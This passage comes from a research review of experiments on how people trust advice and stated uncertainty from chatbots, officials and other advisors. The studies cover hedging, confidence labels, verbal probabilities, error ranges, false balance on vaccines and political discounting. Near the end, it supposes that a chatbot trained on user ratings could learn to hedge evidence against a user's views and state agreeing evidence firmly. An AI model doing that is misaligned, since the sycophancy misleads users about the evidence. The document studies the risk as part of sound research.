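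Differences in study design explain why students gave the advice little weight in Zhang's study but often switched answers in Jones's. Zhang's students saw a fixed answer, sometimes with a justification, and could move part of the way towards it. Jones's students had to choose one of two options while talking to a chatbot that answered their objections and had instructions to win. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a hint, at most a quarter of students gave up the answer they were most sure of.

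The trust ratings conflict as well. Participants trusted human advisors more in Landes's first study and in one of Cheng's experiments, but chatbots more in Maier's. In the Landes and Cheng experiments, everyone read text written by a model and only the name attached to it changed, so the ratings show that people prefer the idea of a human advisor. Maier's participants judged what the advisors had written themselves, and the chatbot gave much fuller answers. People can prefer a human advisor in principle and still be more impressed by a chatbot's answer.

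## Experiments on how a chatbot states its uncertainty

Jones, Landes and their colleagues varied a chatbot's track record and the reasons it gave. Other researchers have varied how sure the chatbot sounds, or marked the parts of its answers that may be wrong. These signals matter most to users who can't check an answer, such as the participants in the photograph task who got no feedback.

### Ways to show uncertainty

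A chatbot that estimates job losses at 2% can express doubt in words ("I'm not sure, but..."), as a number ("60% confident") or with a label under the answer, such as "low confidence". It can also mark part of the answer, for instance by shading the figure "2%" or scoring each step of its reasoning separately. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that words suit chatbots because users already ask questions and make decisions through language. Words are less precise than numbers, but many people find numbers harder to interpret.

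However clearly a chatbot displays its confidence, the display can't be more informative than the figure behind it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common sources for that figure. Software can record the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote the answer. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and see how far the answers agree.

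### The gap between users' confidence and the model's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether 301 Americans could pick up from a model's text any information its internal probabilities contained about which answers were right. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. They gave GPT-4o mini trivia questions, then asked it whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true".

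The models also explained their answers. Participants read the explanations without seeing the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers could then compare both the models' probabilities and the participants' estimates against the same answers.

In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' confidence in the model's answers differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the model's accuracy no better than others did. The models' own confidence figures were much better calibrated than the participants'.

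Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so many were hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that these questions were unusually hard for the models. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling which answers were right.

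In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. Some participants read "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while others read "somewhat sure" or "sure". This was followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

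Participants were much more confident in answers that were worded with more certainty. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this measure with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%.

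A model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer, and a reader who doesn't know the physics can't see where it fails. Steyvers and colleagues think participants took the length of an explanation as a sign of its quality. Justifications seemed to help Zhang's students, but few of Steyvers's participants had the specialist knowledge to check them.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used two cut-offs to match low probabilities to "not sure", middling ones to "somewhat sure" and high ones to "sure", and kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the matching version. In this subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated than with the models' default explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though it was generally still less well calibrated than the models' own confidence.

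This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to trust the wording more, or might stop noticing it. The matched wording also did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could better tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know what to answer instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording might be more useful to people at home, who could look up a doubtful answer.

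All three models are several generations old. Newer models are more accurate and may word their answers differently, so the gaps could now be larger or smaller. The effects of length and wording are more likely to have lasted, because they depend on how people read.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A chatbot can say that it is unsure or that the subject itself is uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the difference in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot answers collected in July 2023. Everyone could also search the internet.

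The search engine was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
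|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for first-person wording. In comparisons within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. The drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

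Random hedges improved accuracy because the search engine was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more careful was likely to help. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search after 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. If the search engine had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably have slowed people down and led them to reject some good answers. The experiment shows that hedges can reduce reliance, but it can't show that they direct doubt to the right answers.

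### Confident wording in different languages

The same hedge may have a different effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and the participant chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

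The researchers also had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer exam questions in each language, including a phrase of confidence or doubt in each answer. To estimate how often a confidently worded answer would be wrong and someone would rely on it, they multiplied the share of these answers that were wrong by the share of confident replies that people relied on.

| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on wrong answers |
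|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

For the smallest Llama model, the estimate ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak confidence, but Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more often than they did in English. This is reasonable in a language where people hedge out of habit, because people learn little from a routine "I think" about how sure the speaker is. A word-for-word translation of an English hedge could therefore be a weaker warning.

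The estimates in the last column assume that participants would rely equally on right and wrong answers, but participants never saw a complete answer. The estimates also cover only confidently worded answers, which were less common in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese speakers would accept more wrong answers overall.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on explicitly confident ones. A chatbot that doesn't mention its confidence will therefore probably sound sure of its answer.

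### Marks on words and reasoning steps

A single hedge covers a whole answer, even when the answer combines well-established facts with a guess. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detailed marks of uncertainty help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

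One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw words shaded red, darker where the model had given them a lower probability.

| Marks | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer was right |
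|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Word-level marks raised agreement, whereas a warning should lower it if the answers are often wrong. Shading a few words may have made the rest look safe. A word's probability also differs from the probability that a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "often" and "usually", which mean nearly the same thing, but a high probability to a wrong dose. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, but opinions were divided.

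Marks on reasoning steps barely changed agreement but reduced outside checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. If so, it saved them effort but didn't make their judgments more accurate. A less favourable explanation is that a diagram of arguments and scores makes an answer look as if it has already been checked. One participant said there was no need to verify anything because the tool had summarised the key information. Participants who saw the diagram were less confident in their final answers, so greater confidence doesn't explain why they checked less.

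None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. With 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also deliberately used typical uncertainty scores, which are often too confident when the answer is wrong, so better scores might have helped. The three formats also differed in visual design and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the results can't isolate the effect of detail.

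### Labels, percentages and learning the truth

Simple labels might avoid some of these problems. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 American users of generative AI each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was either right or wrong, and was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, it came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent label in a bubble, icons for sources, sources together with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

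Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

The format made little difference. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, and many comparisons with the unmarked answer showed no difference. The level of confidence mattered a little more. On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked low confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so an arbitrary confidence signal influenced people roughly as much as whether the answer was true.

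Once participants learned the truth, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust rose by about half a point on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong. Trust fell most after wrong answers given with high confidence, much as Tenney's confident witnesses lost the most credibility when they made errors. Some of the extra fall may reflect higher initial trust in confident answers, so it doesn't show that people ended up trusting a confident chatbot less than one that expressed doubt.

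Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of an answer they hadn't asked for and didn't have to act on, so the results may understate or overstate the effect on reliance. Users also rarely get a correction as clear as the one in the study, so the small initial effect of a confidence label could last.

### When people and models mean different things by "likely"

Even an honest hedge can mislead if the reader takes it to mean something else. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

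In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability. They compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' numbers ranked the expressions in the same order as people's and were close to them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, the models' numbers were somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

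The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 percentage points of the original number. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, a larger error than they would have made by answering "50%" every time.

These differences can make a well-calibrated model misleading. Suppose such a chatbot gives a 51% chance that fewer teenagers will be in work a year from now. Instead of giving the number, it writes that a fall is "possible". A user who was already 60% sure of a fall treats the forecast as independent evidence and revises their odds. The result depends on how they read one word:

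| Probability the user takes "possible" to mean | User's belief in a fall afterwards |
|---|---|
| 17% (low end for people) | 24% |
| 37% (average for people in the older studies) | 47% |
| 51% (what the chatbot meant) | 61% |
| 89% (high end for people) | 92% |

The forecast should have made the user very slightly more confident of a fall. Instead, an average reader would think a fall slightly less likely than not, and two other readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. Testing the chatbot's numerical forecasts would not reveal this problem. Petridis and colleagues make the same general point, that a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still give readers the wrong estimate through its wording.

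Asking a model what a phrase means also doesn't reveal how it uses the phrase in its answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases. They then fitted a separate value for each phrase to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were right. The fitted value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92.

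The method averages the values of all the phrases in an answer, so the value for one phrase depends on the others that appear with it. The values therefore don't mean that GPT-4o was right 36% of the time when it wrote "very likely". "Likely" came out at exactly zero, and "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value, which suggests that the estimates for individual phrases are rough. The broader result, that values fitted to the model generally predicted its errors better than the human ratings did, is more convincing. The human ratings still did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, so a reader who takes a model's words in their ordinary sense learns something about how likely the model is to be right.

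A number would avoid the ambiguity of "possible", but it can be ambiguous in other ways. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. A chatbot could reduce this confusion by saying what the number refers to, as in "a 51% chance that fewer teenagers will be in work next December".

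### Do users ignore or dislike hedges?

In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people paid attention to hedges. Only 4% relied on a reply beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", while 92% relied on one beginning "I'm completely sure it's". Small changes in wording also mattered, as 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% relied on "I'm pretty certain it's".

That task used set phrases instead of real model answers, so people had little else to judge by. When Kim's participants read a full answer with links, first-person hedges lowered agreement by only 6 percentage points. In Warren's experiment, the difference between high and low confidence was about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Hedges seem to have much less effect when they come with a fluent answer. Prominence may also matter. In Steyvers's experiment, the wording opened every explanation,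 often came up again later, and had a strong effect. The objection is wrong if it means that hedges have no effect, but reasonable as a warning against relying on one phrase or a small label.

The evidence that users dislike hedges is more mixed. Kim's participants were less willing to use the search engine again when it hedged in the first person (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges). One complained that it was "very non-committal". This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of human advisors who say they are "not sure". But impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the search engine in Kim's study, and neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy participants found it. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

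In Kim's experiment, the hedges that put people off were also the only wording that significantly improved their accuracy. A company that judged its chatbot by whether users came back, rather than by whether they reached the right answer, might therefore remove the hedges. Users might mind hedges less if a chatbot used them only for answers that were likely to be wrong, instead of for half of all answers.

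Almost none of these tasks were political. Politics was one of the seven categories in Steyvers's trivia questions, but those questions had short, settled answers. Like the laboratory tasks with human advisors, these experiments can't show how a hedge affects someone with a political opinion to defend, who might take "I'm not sure" as a reason to keep that opinion.

The experiments also used questions with known answers, so a chatbot that was unsure lacked knowledge. On the minimum wage, a chatbot may know the studies well and still be unsure because they disagree. If it said only "I'm not sure," readers couldn't tell which kind of doubt it had. Giving the range of published estimates would show them that the studies disagree. Kim's impersonal hedges come closer to this, but they included no range and no reason for the doubt.

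## Experiments on admitting uncertainty about disputed public facts

Outside chatbot research, psychologists have tested how people respond to stated uncertainty about immigration, climate change and vaccines, topics on which many readers already have a view. The advisors in these experiments are statisticians, health agencies and journalists. Participants usually read one short text, then rate how much they trust the text and its source. Few of the experiments measure how much participants' views shift towards what they read.

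### Ranges and verbal hedges

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

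On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. People responded similarly to all three topics, including climate change.

The fourth experiment used a news article which said that 101,000 more people had come to the UK from the EU in 2017 than had left. Adding a range of 68,000 to 132,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but saying that it "could be higher or lower" did. Neither wording changed how much people trusted the civil servants responsible for the statistics.

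The table shows the pooled effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with a text that mentioned no uncertainty.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Someone who had taken 1,484,000 for an exact count should trust it somewhat less after learning that it is an estimate. But the range was only about 5% either way, and people who read the vague statement may have imagined a much larger error.

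The word "uncertainty" may also have put people off. In the third experiment, a version that instead mentioned "a range around this figure", without giving the numbers, did not significantly lower trust. But the difference between the two wordings was small, so this is weak evidence. Adding a single word, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", had no visible effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was.

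Readers also paid little attention to how much uncertainty there was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people did not see the figure as more or less uncertain. They probably did not know what margin of error is normal for unemployment. A chatbot user who has already guessed that job losses will be 10% can at least compare that guess with a range of zero to 6%.

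The researchers then tested a numerical range on the live BBC News website. In October 2019, 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered questions after seeing one of three versions. One version said that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of this version saw the figure as slightly more uncertain than readers of the plain version did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The previous rate was 3.8%, inside the range, so a careful reader might have wondered whether unemployment had risen at all. The readers who chose to answer already thought highly of the statisticians, so the result is limited evidence of how a suspicious public would react.

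The pattern also holds outside Britain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested it with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" reduced trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. Saying only that there was some uncertainty could reduce trust in both. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, giving a range for a forecast of COVID-19 deaths also caused little loss of trust.

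### Evidence that contradicts the reader

People who viewed immigration favourably trusted the EU migration figure and its source more than people who viewed it unfavourably. But van der Bles and colleagues found no sign that the two groups reacted differently to uncertainty about the figure.

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of admitting uncertainty on trust depended heavily on people's prior beliefs. In the first experiment, 601 Americans said how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then read either that the mRNA vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, or that they were not. Half of each group also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. In the second experiment, 1,001 Americans said whether they thought extreme weather had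 become more common since 1900, then were told that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent.

Stating uncertainty about the evidence raised trust among people whose beliefs it contradicted and lowered trust among people whose beliefs it supported. When the hurricane evidence came without a caveat, people whose beliefs fitted it one standard deviation better trusted it 0.50 standard deviations more. With a caveat, the difference was about 0.10. In the vaccine experiment, the caveat reduced the difference from 0.58 to about 0.24.

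For hurricanes, this happened whichever finding people read, so it was not limited to climate sceptics. For vaccines, the pattern was clear when participants read that there was no link but not when they read that there was one, perhaps because the second group happened to include fewer people with strong views.

A caveat may work by making the evidence seem less opposed to what a person thinks. In the hurricane experiment, people whose beliefs conflicted with the evidence saw less conflict when the evidence came with a caveat, and people who agreed with it saw less agreement. This also fits the idea that people judge a source partly by its claims, since a tentative claim gives someone who disagrees less reason to think the source is unreliable.

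However, caveats shifted people's beliefs even when they lowered trust in the message. People who thought vaccines were safe trusted the "no link" message less when it came with a caveat, yet the caveat made them more inclined to believe in a link. Similarly, people who thought extreme weather had increased had less trust in a report of more hurricanes when it was cautious, but the caution still weakened their belief in the increase. These effects on belief were small, and Dries and colleagues found no sign that caveats drove the two sides further apart.

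### Why the two sets of results differ

Dries and colleagues suggest that the earlier messages were not controversial enough, even when they covered controversial topics. The immigration article said that net migration from the EU was the lowest since 2013 but was still adding to the population. Both sides could accept that without changing their minds. One side would find it much harder to accept a statement that vaccines do or do not cause facial paralysis.

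The ratings support this explanation. Attitudes to immigration accounted for only about 3 to 4% of the variation in trust in the migration figure and its source. In the later experiments, how well the evidence fit people's beliefs strongly predicted their trust, so there was a larger difference in trust for a caveat to reduce.

The experiments also differed in the kind of uncertainty they described. A range of 68,000 to 132,000 still means that more people arrived than left, whereas doubt about a link between a vaccine and a disease is about whether there is any effect at all. The verbal wording in the later experiments can't fully explain the difference in results, because the immigration experiment also included a verbal statement, and prior attitudes made no difference to how people took it. That experiment divided about 1,050 people among five versions, so it may also have been too small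 to detect a modest difference between the two sides.

Nobody has yet varied these features in a single experiment, but the most likely cause seems to be how strongly the information conflicts with people's beliefs. If so, users with no firm view would respond to a chatbot's range for job losses as people did to the migration figure, while users convinced that the minimum wage destroys jobs would respond more as people did to the vaccine statement.

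### What the reviews find

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no significant effect in either direction. The overall result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

A common flaw was that the control text already expressed some uncertainty. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an online media magazine's account of the meta-analysis, reports that 18 of the 28 studies had such control texts, which included words such as "about" or "maybe". If such words mattered, these studies would have underestimated the effect of admitting uncertainty. But the experiments on "estimated" and "around" suggest that readers barely notice them, and the seven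 cleaner studies suggest the same.

The average is good evidence against a general loss of trust, but it can't rule out opposite effects that cancel out, such as trust rising among people whom the evidence contradicts and falling among those it supports.

The average also combines different kinds of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement among experts had a small negative effect of 0.12. An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found no study in which reporting expert disagreement had a positive effect, and none in which giving error ranges or probabilities had a negative one.

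Those findings suggest opposite reactions to a chatbot that says published estimates on the minimum wage run from zero to about 10%. People generally accept a range, but they tend to dislike disagreement among experts, and this range exists because economists disagree.

### When the evidence changes later

Ratings taken straight after a message can miss the main benefit of admitting uncertainty. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In one version, the official said firmly that the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the official said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that some things were still unknown. Everyone then read that the best new research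 put effectiveness nearer to 40%.

The two groups trusted the official equally at first. The new figure reduced trust in both groups, but more in the confident official's group, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in that group. The cautious official had been wrong too, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%, but people seem to have given credit for the warning that the figure might change.

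Besides giving different figures, the confident official promised that the vaccine would bring infections down and that restrictions would end, while the cautious one only hoped so. Some of the loss of trust may therefore have come from the broken promise. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, used a different claim, a health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. In this experiment with 800 people, communicating uncertainty again protected the authority from a loss of trust when the finding changed.

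This resembles the court experiments in which a confident witness lost more credibility after an error than a hesitant witness did. Admitting uncertainty can protect credibility in this way only if people find out about the error, which chatbot users seldom do.

### Balanced and persuasive messages

People can trust a message without agreeing with it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive official texts with balanced versions that gave risks as well as benefits, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

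The first experiment compared the persuasive and balanced versions of a text about COVID-19 vaccines among 1,959 unvaccinated British adults. The persuasive version came from the website of Britain's National Health Service and called the vaccines "safe and effective". On average, participants trusted both versions equally. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, while the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive one slightly more. The version people read made no difference to whether they intended to be vaccinated.

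In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a new nuclear power station. They rated the balanced text 4.92 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70. The gain again came mainly from people who were sceptical at the start. Yet readers of the persuasive text were more likely to support the power station.

Kerr and colleagues did not ask about support before people read the texts, so the persuasive text may have won people over, the balanced one may have put them off, or both. Either effect could be reasonable, since the balanced text gave people information that counted against the plan. The balanced texts also differed in several ways, so the experiments can't show how much of the extra trust came from admitting uncertainty. But they show that a developer who judges a chatbot by how many users come to agree with it could end up removing the information that made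 sceptics trust it.

### Uncertainty where the evidence is settled

To be balanced, a writer has to say which way the evidence points. False balance means presenting two positions as if the evidence supported them about equally when it strongly favours one.

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that vaccines have no link to autism. On 19 November 2025 it changed its website to say that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". That statement leaves out the large body of research that looked for a link and found none. Read literally, it is hard to refute, because no study can exclude an effect too small to detect.

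*A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Most people were unsure about the claim rather than firmly convinced, and many were open to persuasion.

Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the new wording in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. According to *Words matter*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, the researchers divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the old statement, one read the new statement and one read neither. Participants then answered questions about vaccines, science and government on seven-point scales.

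Those who read the new statement thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They were also more inclined to accept conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar whatever their politics. According to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the old statement, by contrast, tended to reduce uncertainty and encourage vaccination.

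Besides expressing doubt, the new text told readers that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That accusation could lower trust in the CDC and encourage conspiracy theories on its own, so the experiment is better evidence about the whole statement than about uncertainty alone. The experiment also measured what people intended to do after a single reading.

An older experiment supports the idea that people respond to a clear statement of consensus. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people who read about the medical consensus endorsed the claim linking vaccines to autism less strongly (an average of 2.15) than 43 people in a control group (3.07). The difference was statistically significant, though the control group was small.

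In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, a researcher on the CDC study, says that emphasising uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". According to the same account, the study is not an argument against openness about uncertainty. A chatbot that used the same cautious wording for vaccines and autism as for the minimum wage would mislead people about at least one of the two topics.

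### From officials to chatbots

Ranges have had an advantage over vague admissions of doubt with statisticians, health information and human sports forecasters, so they probably have the same advantage with chatbots. Words such as "estimated" are probably also as weak with chatbots as they are elsewhere. If developers relied on them to warn users, few users would probably notice.

It is less clear that a chatbot would keep people's trust as easily as a statistics office does. Most of the experiments used invented texts, and many named no particular source. When official figures come with a caveat, readers can usually assume that the data are uncertain, but a chatbot may be uncertain because of gaps in its own knowledge. People also use chatbots far more often than they read caveats in an experiment, and Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*,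 know of no research on whether hearing about uncertainty repeatedly affects trust.

Trust in a range also doesn't show how people will use it. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted numerical ranges. A user who expects job losses of 10% might accept a chatbot's range of zero to 6% as honest and then settle on 6%, the end closest to their own view. This would count as a success in the trust experiments, even if 6% was not a sensible reading of the evidence.

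All of these texts made claims about facts or forecasts, so the results provide little evidence about how a chatbot should express doubt on a question of value. The view that immigration should fall, for example, cannot have an error range the way an immigration figure can.

An official also writes one statement for everybody, while a chatbot often has information about the user's views. In the vaccine and hurricane experiments, people preferred caveats on evidence that contradicted their views and firm statements of evidence that supported them. If chatbot users rate answers the same way, a developer who trains a model on those ratings could teach it to hedge evidence against a user's views and state supporting evidence with certainty. Two users with opposite views would then see the same studies described with different levels of confidence. This would be a form of sycophancy even if the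 chatbot gave both the same estimate.

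## Experiments on political topics

People who think a chatbot's politics are opposed to their own may discount everything it tells them, even on subjects unrelated to politics. Psychologists first studied this kind of discounting with advisors whom participants believed to be human.

### Like-minded advisors

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The categories were random, so participants could only guess. After each guess, they saw the answer of one of four sources, supposedly earlier participants, and learned who had been right. Between guesses, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as the claim that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics, and saw the same source's response.

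The four sources were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants then classified 120 new shapes without feedback, and for each one chose which of two sources to hear from. They expected a bonus for doing well. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

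| Source | Chosen, first experiment | Chosen, second experiment | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 (first experiment) | Participants switched when it disagreed (first experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% right | 33% | 33% | 75 | 62% |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 30% | 27% | 69 | 57% |
| Opposed, 80% right | 24% | 23% | 63 | 58% |
| Opposed, 50% right | 13% | 18% | 56 | 42% |

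Participants preferred like-minded sources to equally accurate opposed ones. In the first experiment, they also preferred a like-minded source that was guessing to an opposed source that was usually right. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance. Shared politics clearly made a source more attractive, but whether it outweighed accuracy is less certain.

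The ratings suggest that participants misjudged the sources' ability rather than knowingly favoring their own side. Once Marks and colleagues controlled for perceived competence, political similarity no longer predicted how often people switched. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, reached a similar conclusion with a paid task about the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines. Democrats made less use of accurate information when it came from Republicans, and wrongly believed that fellow Democrats were better at the task. Raising the stakes did not change their stated beliefs, which suggests the beliefs were sincere. The mistaken belief was much weaker among Republicans. Participants changed their minds substantially after receiving feedback suggesting that the other party was competent.

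Marks's participants also gave too little weight to accurate advisors, whether or not those advisors shared their politics. Someone who is guessing should always switch when a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees, but participants switched only about 60% of the time. These results come from the participants who could reliably say which sources shared their politics, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. People who pay less attention to politics might discount advice less on political grounds.

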